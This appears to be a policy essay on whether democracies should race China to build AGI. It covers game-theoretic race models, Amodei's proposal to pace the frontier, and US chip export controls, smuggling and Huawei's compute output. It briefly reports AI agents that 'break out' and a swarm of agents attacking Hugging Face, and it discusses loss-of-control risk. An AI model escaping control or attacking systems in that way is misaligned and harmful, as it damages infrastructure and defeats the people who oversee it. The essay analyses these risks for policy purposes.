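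The comparison should also be between equally capable models. A Chinese company may have a cleaner record only because its agents can't yet break out. If the lag stays at six or seven months, then by early 2027 Chinese models should be as capable as those that attacked Hugging Face. How Chinese companies test their models at that point will be much better evidence than their record so far. Even that comparison will slightly favour them, since they can learn from OpenAI's published mistakes.

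Finally, a fair comparison requires that outsiders be equally likely to learn of failures in both countries. Suppose American and Chinese developers each had 100 serious incidents in a year. If 60% of the American incidents became public and 10% of the Chinese ones did, the Americans would appear six times as reckless. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so METR's 44 incidents are very weak evidence of which country is more careful.

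But democracies keep secrets too. Journalists and evaluators can see much more of OpenAI's work than of the American military's classified work. The comparison between democracies and dictatorships is therefore least reliable for armies and intelligence agencies, which might be among the first to use an AGI.

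## Whether the threat justifies developing AGI faster

The first four premises are that an authoritarian state is trying to build AGI, could succeed, would use it with less restraint than others, and would do grave harm. Even if all four are true, it doesn't follow that democracies should develop AGI faster. Doing so would make the authoritarian state less likely to win, but could also make somebody more likely to build an AI that nobody can control.

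Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing narrowly, as making decisions about frontier AI mainly in order to reach AGI before anyone else. A racing country avoids rules that might slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals' developers. A country that wants to stay ahead but accepts delays for safety isn't racing in this sense.

### Why racing can look unavoidable

The usual argument for developing AGI faster is that if we don't build it, an authoritarian government will, and that would be worse. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a blunt version: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the argument, model it as a game between two countries. In each cell, the first number is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

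| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, which makes it a dominant strategy. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back wouldn't solve it, because each country would gain by breaking the promise.

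Only the order of the numbers matters. The 4 stands for superiority over the rival and the 0 for being at the rival's mercy. The 2 reflects a belief that racing is worse than mutual restraint but much better than losing.

One reason to favour racing is that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, and slower development would delay those benefits. Another is that safety researchers need powerful models to study and can use them as assistants, so slower progress in AI might slow safety research too.

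### When a race can destroy both sides

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong, and they revise them in three steps.

| Version | Both hold back | Lone racer | Both race | Lone abstainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race adds catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation makes both safer | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

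The first revision lowers the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 to account for the dangers of haste. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Technical research also can't remove every danger. A perfectly obedient AGI could still provoke a preventive war or help a small group seize power, and the laws and treaties that might prevent this take time. The lower payoff doesn't change what each country should do, but it leaves both worse off if they race.

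The next revision lowers the payoff for racing alone to 3, because AGI may not bring a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say racing is then no longer dominant. But racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races, so a nervous government would probably race anyway.

Only the last revision gives a government a positive reason to hold back. If mutual restraint is worth 5, each country does best to hold back when the other does and to race when the other races. That value depends on the two countries cooperating on safety and being able to check on each other, so this version of the argument requires a workable agreement as well as a dangerous race.

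Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar result more directly, by pointing out that a country racing alone is in danger too. They grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and well informed. But an AI that could defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. A rival that saw the AI coming might attack, and the few people in charge of the AI could overthrow their own democracy. Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

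The payoffs determine how much each country needs to trust the other. Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, holding back is worth 10*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better if *q* is above one in nine. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final numbers, the threshold is one in three. With the original numbers, no amount of trust is enough to make holding back better. These fractions shouldn't be taken literally, but they support Katzke and Futerman's point that inspections don't have to be perfect if racing is bad enough.

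A government that understands the danger might still build superintelligence. In an example from the same paper, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it goes ahead, and that there is a 20% chance China will build superintelligence if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. An agreement that cut China's chance to 5% would reverse the decision.

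*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an even worse possibility, which it calls the "suicide region", in which countries expect to lose by racing but race anyway because they expect to lose more by coming second. A country that expects a payoff of −10 from coming first and −20 from coming second will still try to come first. The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change these payoffs. If that is right, warning governments about the danger isn't enough unless racing also becomes less attractive or restraint becomes safer.

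### How much danger would change the answer

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), analyses when a prisoner's dilemma turns into a game in which restraint can last. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents dangers such as loss of control, misuse and war.

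A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. It gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from this and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If *c* is larger, neither has a reason to accelerate first, though both could still race if each expects the other to.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2 (all invented values). A country that accelerates alone then gains 0.3 × 80, or 24, before subtracting *c*. If *c* is 10, both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each at the normal pace. If *c* is 40, a country that accelerates alone gets 44 instead of 60, so neither has a reason to abandon the normal pace.

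Even when *c* is 40, however, a country whose rival has already accelerated does better by accelerating too, because it gets 20 instead of −4. This result rests on the questionable assumption that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Two hurried projects are probably more dangerous than one, since either could go wrong. If joining in added more than 24 to the cost, the country should keep to the normal pace even against a racing rival. For someone who is sure that China will race, how much danger a second hurried project adds is the most important question in the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't take a position on it, but argue that no rival is certain to race and that holding back makes a rival less likely to do so.

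Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. The countries can agree on the normal pace, each threatening to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, but the threat works only if there is time to carry it out. Suppose the numbers above apply with *c* at 10, and each round without AGI is worth 1 to each country if both keep to the normal pace, 0 if both accelerate, and 2 to a country that cheats alone. The agreement holds if AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, but collapses at 50%. Agreements are therefore easier to keep while AGI still seems distant, which is also when governments feel the least need for them.

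*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, is more pessimistic. It models a contest in which the United States and China sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, but cooperation becomes possible when the model includes existential risks that accumulate over time.

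The results differ so much that none of these models can establish which game Washington and Beijing are playing. The models are more useful for identifying which beliefs affect the outcome. In both RAND papers, restraint becomes more likely when both governments think AGI could ruin them.

### Why enmity and information can make a race more dangerous

In an older and very influential model, teams decide how careful to be instead of whether to race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, use these variables:

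- Each team has a level of skill.
- Each chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins.
- Enmity, *e*, also runs from 0 to 1. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe. At 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.
- The number of teams can vary, and so can what they know about one another's skill.

The winner is the team with the highest skill minus safety, so a weaker team can win by cutting corners.

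Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake only by going below *s* − *d*. Winning is then worth slightly less than *s* − *d* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower will therefore reduce safety to overtake if *s* is greater than *d* ÷ *e*, so the leader can't go above that level without risking being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the teams are complete enemies (*e* = 1), the safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

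How cautious the leader in an AGI race can be depends on how much the follower fears losing. If the United States is ahead, how cautious its developers can be depends on Beijing's fear of an American victory, not Washington's fear of a Chinese one. American talk of "global dominance" could increase Beijing's fear and leave American companies with less time for safety.

Information can add to the danger because teams that know they are nearly tied have the most to gain from taking fewer precautions. Suppose two complete enemies could each have any skill level from 0 to 4, and neither knows its own level or its rival's. A team that gives up a tenth of its safety raises its chance of winning only from 50% to about 52%, and then has a 10% chance of disaster if it wins. The gain isn't worth the risk, so both teams can keep full precautions. If they know both skill levels, they will sometimes be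 almost tied and abandon nearly all their precautions. Averaged over every possible gap in skill, the chance of disaster is then about 23%.

This result is about knowing a rival's ability, but in a trust dilemma, knowing that a rival is keeping a promise to go slowly would make both sides safer. However, it is often hard to learn one without the other, since an inspector who checks how a laboratory trains its models will probably also find out how good they are.

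### How bad would dominance have to be?

The choice also depends on how bad authoritarian dominance would be compared with a catastrophe from loss of control. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the catastrophe counts as a harm of 1 and authoritarian dominance as a harm of *a*. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and, if that doesn't happen, a 10% chance of dominance. Going slowly carries a 5% chance of catastrophe and, if that doesn't happen, a 40% chance of dominance.

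- Expected cost of racing: 0.15 + (0.85 × 0.10 × *a*) = 0.15 + 0.085*a*
- Expected cost of going slowly: 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.40 × *a*) = 0.05 + 0.38*a*

Racing is better if 0.295*a* is greater than 0.10, so *a* must exceed about 0.34. Someone who thinks dominance is half as bad as catastrophe (*a* = 0.5) should therefore race.

If the rival also slows down, the chance of dominance might fall from 40% to 20%. Going slowly then has an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.19*a*, and racing is better only if *a* exceeds about 0.95. The person who wanted to race should now hold back, even though their view of dictatorship hasn't changed.

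Other assumptions move the threshold a long way in both directions.

| Situation | Catastrophe if slow | Dominance if slow | Racing is better if *a* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival keeps racing | 5% | 40% | 0.34 |
| Rival slows too | 5% | 20% | 0.95 |
| Rival keeps racing and may lose control itself | 12% | 40% | 0.11 |
| Rival slows too, and both become safer | 3% | 20% | 1.10 |
| Rival keeps racing, but AGI rarely brings dominance | 5% | 15% | 1.74 |

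The third row contains the best argument for racing. A country that slows down alone is still exposed to its rival's mistakes, so it gives up much of its lead for a small gain in safety. The last row reflects the doubts about whether a lead in AGI would let one country dominate the others. Racing makes sense to someone who shares those doubts only if they think dominance is far worse than catastrophe.

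People disagree about *a*. Katzke and Futerman cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who said of the fear that an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. That implies a very low *a*. A government that cares only about its own survival might put *a* at 1, since it would not survive either outcome. For everyone else, *a* depends largely on whether the dictatorship could ever fall, because people can recover from even a long tyranny, but not from extinction.

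The example also leaves out the chance that the winner of the race stops being a democracy. Including it would raise the threshold, because most of the work in a race happens in secret, with little time for public oversight.

### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

One option between racing and stopping is to keep a lead and use the extra time for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a version in 2024, arguing that a two-year lead could allow a six-month pause. Dario Amodei made the idea the centre of public debate in September 2026.

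Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it now helps to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weaker models of the time. He considers today's models good subjects for study and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

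The proposal has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The evaluators check how the company trains its models as well as the finished products, and they report incidents.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
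3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of checking compliance.

Companies would keep training new models but take longer to make them safe. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. In November, Amodei (2026) then outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

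Dario Amodei's rivals responded favourably. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the same problem for weeks, and he promised to admit independent evaluators, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan, that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that xAI had just raised $20 billion to speed up its work. Until somebody sets a limit, a company can agree that everyone should slow down without giving up much.

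Donald Trump refused to slow down. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman answered indirectly, saying Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Trump's refusal didn't end the proposal. Amodei says the safety standards that Trump and the companies signed later that month recommend steps similar to embedded evaluators.

Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". This is partly true, because Amodei also wants tighter limits on chips and on copying American models, and his plan is meant to keep China behind. Beijing would have little reason to accept such an arrangement unless it feared losing control of AI. The American and Chinese governments did agree in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents,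 which is much easier to accept than a limit on progress.

### How large a lead is enough?

Amodei says that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead over China, so they should make that lead as large as possible. Qian objects that nobody says when it would be large enough. People in Washington told her that the United States needed to be further ahead before it could comfortably slow down, but none could name a figure. She concludes that in practice the answer is "the larger, the better", and that getting ahead first could become a permanent excuse for not regulating.

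Qian thinks part of the problem is that people keep changing what they measure. When tests show China behind in frontier models, they worry that it is ahead in selling AI, spreading it through the economy or getting people abroad to use its open models. No lead in frontier models will reassure someone with those worries.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it should lead in. A lead matters if it lets one side do something the other can't counter, such as disabling the other's weapons through hacking. A slightly better score on a general test may make no such difference. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistently treating AI as uncontrollable when discussing safety and as an obedient weapon when discussing China. This seems unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says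 that Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and that they could dominate democracies militarily if they kept control.

A more serious difficulty is that Amodei wants an extra year or two, but by his own numbers the present lead is only about six or seven months. If only American companies slowed down to gain that time, China would pass them. To avoid this, they would need a much larger lead, or China would have to slow down as well. If Chinese companies rely heavily on copying American models, an American slowdown would hold them back a little too, but nobody has measured by how much.

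A government could work out how long a lead it needs by starting with the time required for the safety work it wants done. Suppose testing and repairs take four months, the estimate of the lead could be wrong by three months, and theft might shorten the lead by another two. The government would then need a nine-month lead, so the present lead would be two or three months too short. These figures are invented, but officials could replace them with real ones, which would give Qian a specific estimate to dispute.

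In the Armstrong model, the answer also depends on hostility. A leader can take every precaution if its lead is at least the time a rival could save by skipping safety work, multiplied by the rival's enmity. If skipping all safety work would save a rival 12 months, the leader needs a six-month lead when the rival's enmity is 0.5, and a 12-month lead when the rival is a complete enemy, with an enmity of 1. Reassuring Beijing about what the United States would do with AGI could therefore be worth as much as several months of extra lead.

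### Objections from both sides

A large, one-sided slowdown could help China, since Chinese developers could use the time to catch up and would still run their own risks. Some supporters of racing think any slowdown would help China, but they treat every month as equally valuable. A country six months ahead can spend two months on testing and still be first, and some of the most useful measures, such as reporting incidents, take almost no time. Testing may even protect the lead if it prevents an accident that would have stopped the leading company's work.

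Opponents of racing object to pursuing a large lead. Katzke and Futerman argue that a country can build superintelligence without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race to win. It might keep the project secret, which is unlikely because the data centres are so large and so many people are involved. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

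Theft creates a similar problem. The leader soon loses its lead if rivals can steal its work, but preventing theft gives them more reason to attack. A lead big enough to leave time for safety work could therefore also frighten China into acting. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI.

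This argument is strong against rushing to build superintelligence that would make one country supreme. It is weaker against Amodei's plan, because a lead of a year in ordinary AI progress probably wouldn't threaten China's nuclear deterrent, and Beijing has lived with an American lead for years without going to war over it. The risk would grow if American leaders said they meant to use AGI to dominate China, or if AI began to improve itself so quickly that Chinese leaders thought they had only months to respond.

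## Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment

The United States tries to preserve a lead over China mainly by restricting sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. These export controls ban sales of listed goods to listed countries or buyers, or require a licence for them. They are the best available test of premise 5, that outsiders can prevent or delay the harm at an acceptable cost, because they have applied to AI chips since October 2022, and supporters and critics have had time to collect evidence.

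### Why chips are the target

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, McGuire notes that the compute used in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Developers also need compute for experiments and for serving customers. A government can withhold chips from a rival more easily than it can stop the rival from training mathematicians or building power stations, because very few companies can make the best chips.

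American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of these chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips that feed it data. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Chip factories rely on equipment from a few suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon.

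Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them. SMIC cannot buy ASML's best chipmaking machines, and McGuire judged in December 2025 that it was stuck at a generation of manufacturing that Nvidia last used for its 2020 A100 chip. Banning chip sales reduces China's supply immediately, and banning equipment sales keeps Chinese factories from making up the difference.

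### What the rules cover and how a licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the US export rules. It rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,832.

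The 2022 rules also restricted chips based on how fast they exchange data, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced that test with performance density, which is processing power relative to a chip's area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through them. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls, and claimed authority over more goods made outside the United States, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American technology, which gives the United States a legal basis for restricting what a Taiwanese company makes for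 Huawei.

An exporter who wants to sell a listed item applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips for buyers in China from a "presumption of denial", under which BIS almost always refuses, to "case-by-case review", under which it weighs each application. The exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait, that sales of the product to China will not exceed half of its American sales, and that the buyer will keep out unauthorised remote users. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips.

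The policy has changed direction several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Washington bans sales to China of chips as good as the A100, and restricts equipment |
| October 2023 | It closes gaps in the rules and adds more countries |
| December 2024 | It adds HBM and more equipment |
| January 2025 | The outgoing Biden administration issues the "diffusion rule", which would require licences worldwide |
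| April 2025 | The Trump administration bans the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China |
| May 2025 | It announces that it won't enforce the diffusion rule |
| July–August 2025 | It allows the H20 again, in return for 15% of Nvidia's revenue from the sales |
| September 2025 | Beijing tells its big technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Washington allows sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing power, for a 25% fee |
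| November 2026 | It restricts remote use of chips abroad and formally repeals the diffusion rule |

The reversals reflect two incompatible theories. The original rules assume China should have as little advanced compute as possible, but when the administration allowed H20 sales to China again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to keep China "addicted" to American technology, according to Quartz's *China is banning its tech firms from buying Nvidia's chips*.

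### The November rule and the pending bills

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy the best American chips could apparently rent them in another country. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes a new rule meant to stop this. A seller now needs a licence if it knows a foreign data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. It must also be able to identify the data centre's customers, and BIS will treat a refusal to disclose them as a warning sign. At 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would take about seven years to do the computation Epoch AI estimates went into GPT-5, so the limit is far below what a frontier developer needs.

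The same rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). But it doesn't cover chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States, because those chips were never exported. The rule may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to say its rules didn't cover renting out computing capacity, and that it had backed a bill that would have given it authority to regulate it.

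Congress is close to tightening export controls further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, and restrict remote access to advanced chips. Eastland puts the ban at 18 months or more, while Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a draft that would make it permanent.
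- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sold abroad.
- The Match Act would have Washington negotiate with its allies over sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and then impose its own limits on their companies.

### Sales to the Gulf monarchies

A policy aimed at authoritarian governments in general would make Washington reluctant to sell chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, whose rulers cannot be voted out. The diffusion rule did limit chip sales to the Emirates. It divided countries into three groups: close allies with almost free access, arms-embargoed countries such as China with none, and a middle group with national caps. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) lists the Emirates in the middle group, alongside India, Israel and Poland.

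The Trump administration dropped the caps and approved large sales. McGuire reports a plan to sell the Emirates 35,000 GB300 chips, which together have half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China in 2025. They also have nearly 160 times the compute that triggers the new licence requirement when a foreign data centre serves Chinese companies.

The case for treating the Gulf states differently is that neither has a developer near the frontier or threatens American forces, and both need Washington's approval for further chip shipments. That gives Washington some influence over how they behave, though less over how they use chips they have already installed. Another common argument for selling to them, that China would do so if America refused, is weak for now because Huawei can't meet demand even within China.

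These reasons all concern strategic rivalry and have little to do with how a government treats its people. A Gulf ruler could use a large data centre to monitor a whole population as easily as Beijing could. The controls are therefore a policy against China's AI industry, and someone who supports them because dictators can't be trusted with AGI should find the Gulf sales hard to accept.

### How much compute China can make

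Anthropic's forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027 comes from McGuire's analysis. He multiplied the performance of each company's chips, taken from their published plans, by the number each was likely to make. He assumed that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips in 2025 and would raise output by half each year. For Huawei he used two scenarios. In the median scenario, Huawei makes one million chips in 2026 and two million in 2027, and produces under 3% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 1% in 2027. The high scenario doubles Huawei's chip output and gives the 4% and 2% figures that Anthropic cites.

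Huawei's share falls even though its output grows, because Nvidia is improving its chips much faster. McGuire expected Nvidia's best chip to go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's best to 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Epoch AI also estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's and identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the bottleneck.

Estimates of the overall American advantage vary widely because they compare different things.

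| Source | Comparison | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, citing another study | Compute available to each country if Washington tightens its rules | About 11 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | Compute made in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | 21 to 49 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | Compute obtained in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | 31 to 1 |
| The same estimate | With sales of the B30A, a Blackwell chip for China | Under 4 to 1 |

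The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives a range of 21 to 49 because Nvidia's newest chips score much higher on tests that use very low-precision numbers. In congressional testimony, David Feith of the Hudson Institute cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce compute equivalent to between 62,000 and 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States, a ratio of at least 43 to 1.

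McGuire, Feith and Anthropic all want strict export controls, and Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) supports their view. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked HBM, which the United States had restricted in December 2024. Nobody outside Huawei knows exactly how many chips it makes.

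Chinese developers also say that a shortage of chips is holding them back. DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its main constraint, and RAND found that ByteDance and Baidu have complained about it too. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of American chip supplies "huge, really huge". They may exaggerate because they want more chips, but admitting a shortage to investors and customers is bad for business, which makes the complaints more credible. Chinese officials and state media mostly call the controls futile, but they also have a motive, since they want the US government to drop them.

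### The chips Beijing turned away

China has refused many of the chips that the US government has allowed it to buy. After the US ban on H20 sales ended, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, Lau and colleagues report. Nvidia later made some licensed sales to China, which reached $2.4 billion, or about 2% of its revenue, in the quarter that ended in October, before it stopped shipments, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, but Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 more were waiting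 in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports.

*Ball game's over* (Brookings, 2026) argues that China has turned away US chips because it is protecting Huawei's market, expects Washington to change the rules again and cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about having the best model. This is more convincing than McGuire's view that China rejected the H20 to bargain for something better, since Beijing was then offered a much better chip and still kept most of the supply out. In the early 2000s China similarly kept out Visa and Mastercard, and put up with a worse payment system, until its own network had caught up.

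The chips that Beijing was holding back in Hong Kong had about as much computing power as Huawei would make in a year. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's best chip performed 60% as well as an H100, so the one million chips Huawei makes in his median scenario for 2026 are equivalent to at most 600,000 H100s. The Hong Kong chips are some of the best evidence against the idea that China is racing to build AGI, because a government in such a race would hardly leave them in storage.

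### Smuggled and rented chips

Some restricted chips reach China anyway. Anthropic describes a federal case against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. If an eight-chip server costs $300,000, that would be roughly 67,000 chips, or about a ninth of the median estimate of Huawei's 2026 output in H100 equivalents. Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift* reports that investigators had seized $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in another case, which became public the day Trump announced the H200 sales. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals worth over $100 million each. The bill would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of any resulting fines.

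Huawei also evaded the manufacturing rules. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and suspects that most of Huawei's recent chips may contain them. If so, Chinese factories are even further behind than they appear from Huawei's sales.

Renting restricted chips abroad may have mattered as much as smuggling them. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. Anthropic also says, citing US officials and press reports, that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips.

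Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, long played down chip smuggling. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he now believed "computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it", according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. He blamed companies several steps down the supply chain and denied that Nvidia had knowingly broken the rules.

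Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company and a large Nvidia customer. Nvidia's top lawyer put the company on a no-sale list in June 2025 after Megaspeed blocked some inspections. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)). The Commerce Department did not blacklist Megaspeed until November 2026. Senators also asked about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials suspect of working for Beijing. Huang said he had not believed that she worked for Beijing and had never given her confidential information.

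The testimony is good evidence that smuggling happens, because Nvidia had strong reasons to deny it, but it doesn't show how much compute reached China. Nvidia now requires cloud companies abroad to use software that can report where its processors are, which might eventually lead to better estimates of that amount. Similar technology could help countries verify an agreement on AI.

### Do the controls strengthen China's own industry?

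Nvidia and AMD argue that tighter controls speed up China's efforts to build a fully domestic chip industry, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports. Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90% of China's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Forkast cites a Bernstein Research projection that domestic chips will have 55% of the Chinese market by 2027, up from 17% in 2023. RAND also expected the controls to strengthen parts of China's chip industry but still limit what Chinese developers could do.

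Market share is a poor measure of success, however, because it rises when imports stop, even if local factories make no more chips. Supporters of the controls add that Beijing was subsidising chipmakers for years before 2022. The Institute for Progress expects Beijing to keep reserving customers for them whatever Washington does, so American sales would add to China's compute without replacing Chinese chips. Beijing's handling of the H20 and H200 supports this prediction, since it protected Huawei's market even when American chips were on offer.

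The objection is stronger over a longer period. Chinese companies that would have bought from Nvidia now pay Huawei and adapt their software to its chips, and those investments could produce a serious competitor in the 2030s. Brookings quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee's comment that the diffusion rule seemed "optimized for a world where transformative AI emerges within 3–5 years". The controls as a whole also make most sense to people who expect AGI soon.

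Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that chip scarcity also probably prompted many of the efficient methods that Chinese companies have published. But Anthropic argues that finding such methods takes a lot of compute, because researchers must run many experiments. American companies can also read the published methods and apply them with far more chips. Efficiency therefore helps China follow closely but is unlikely to put it ahead.

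### Costs to companies and to relations with Beijing

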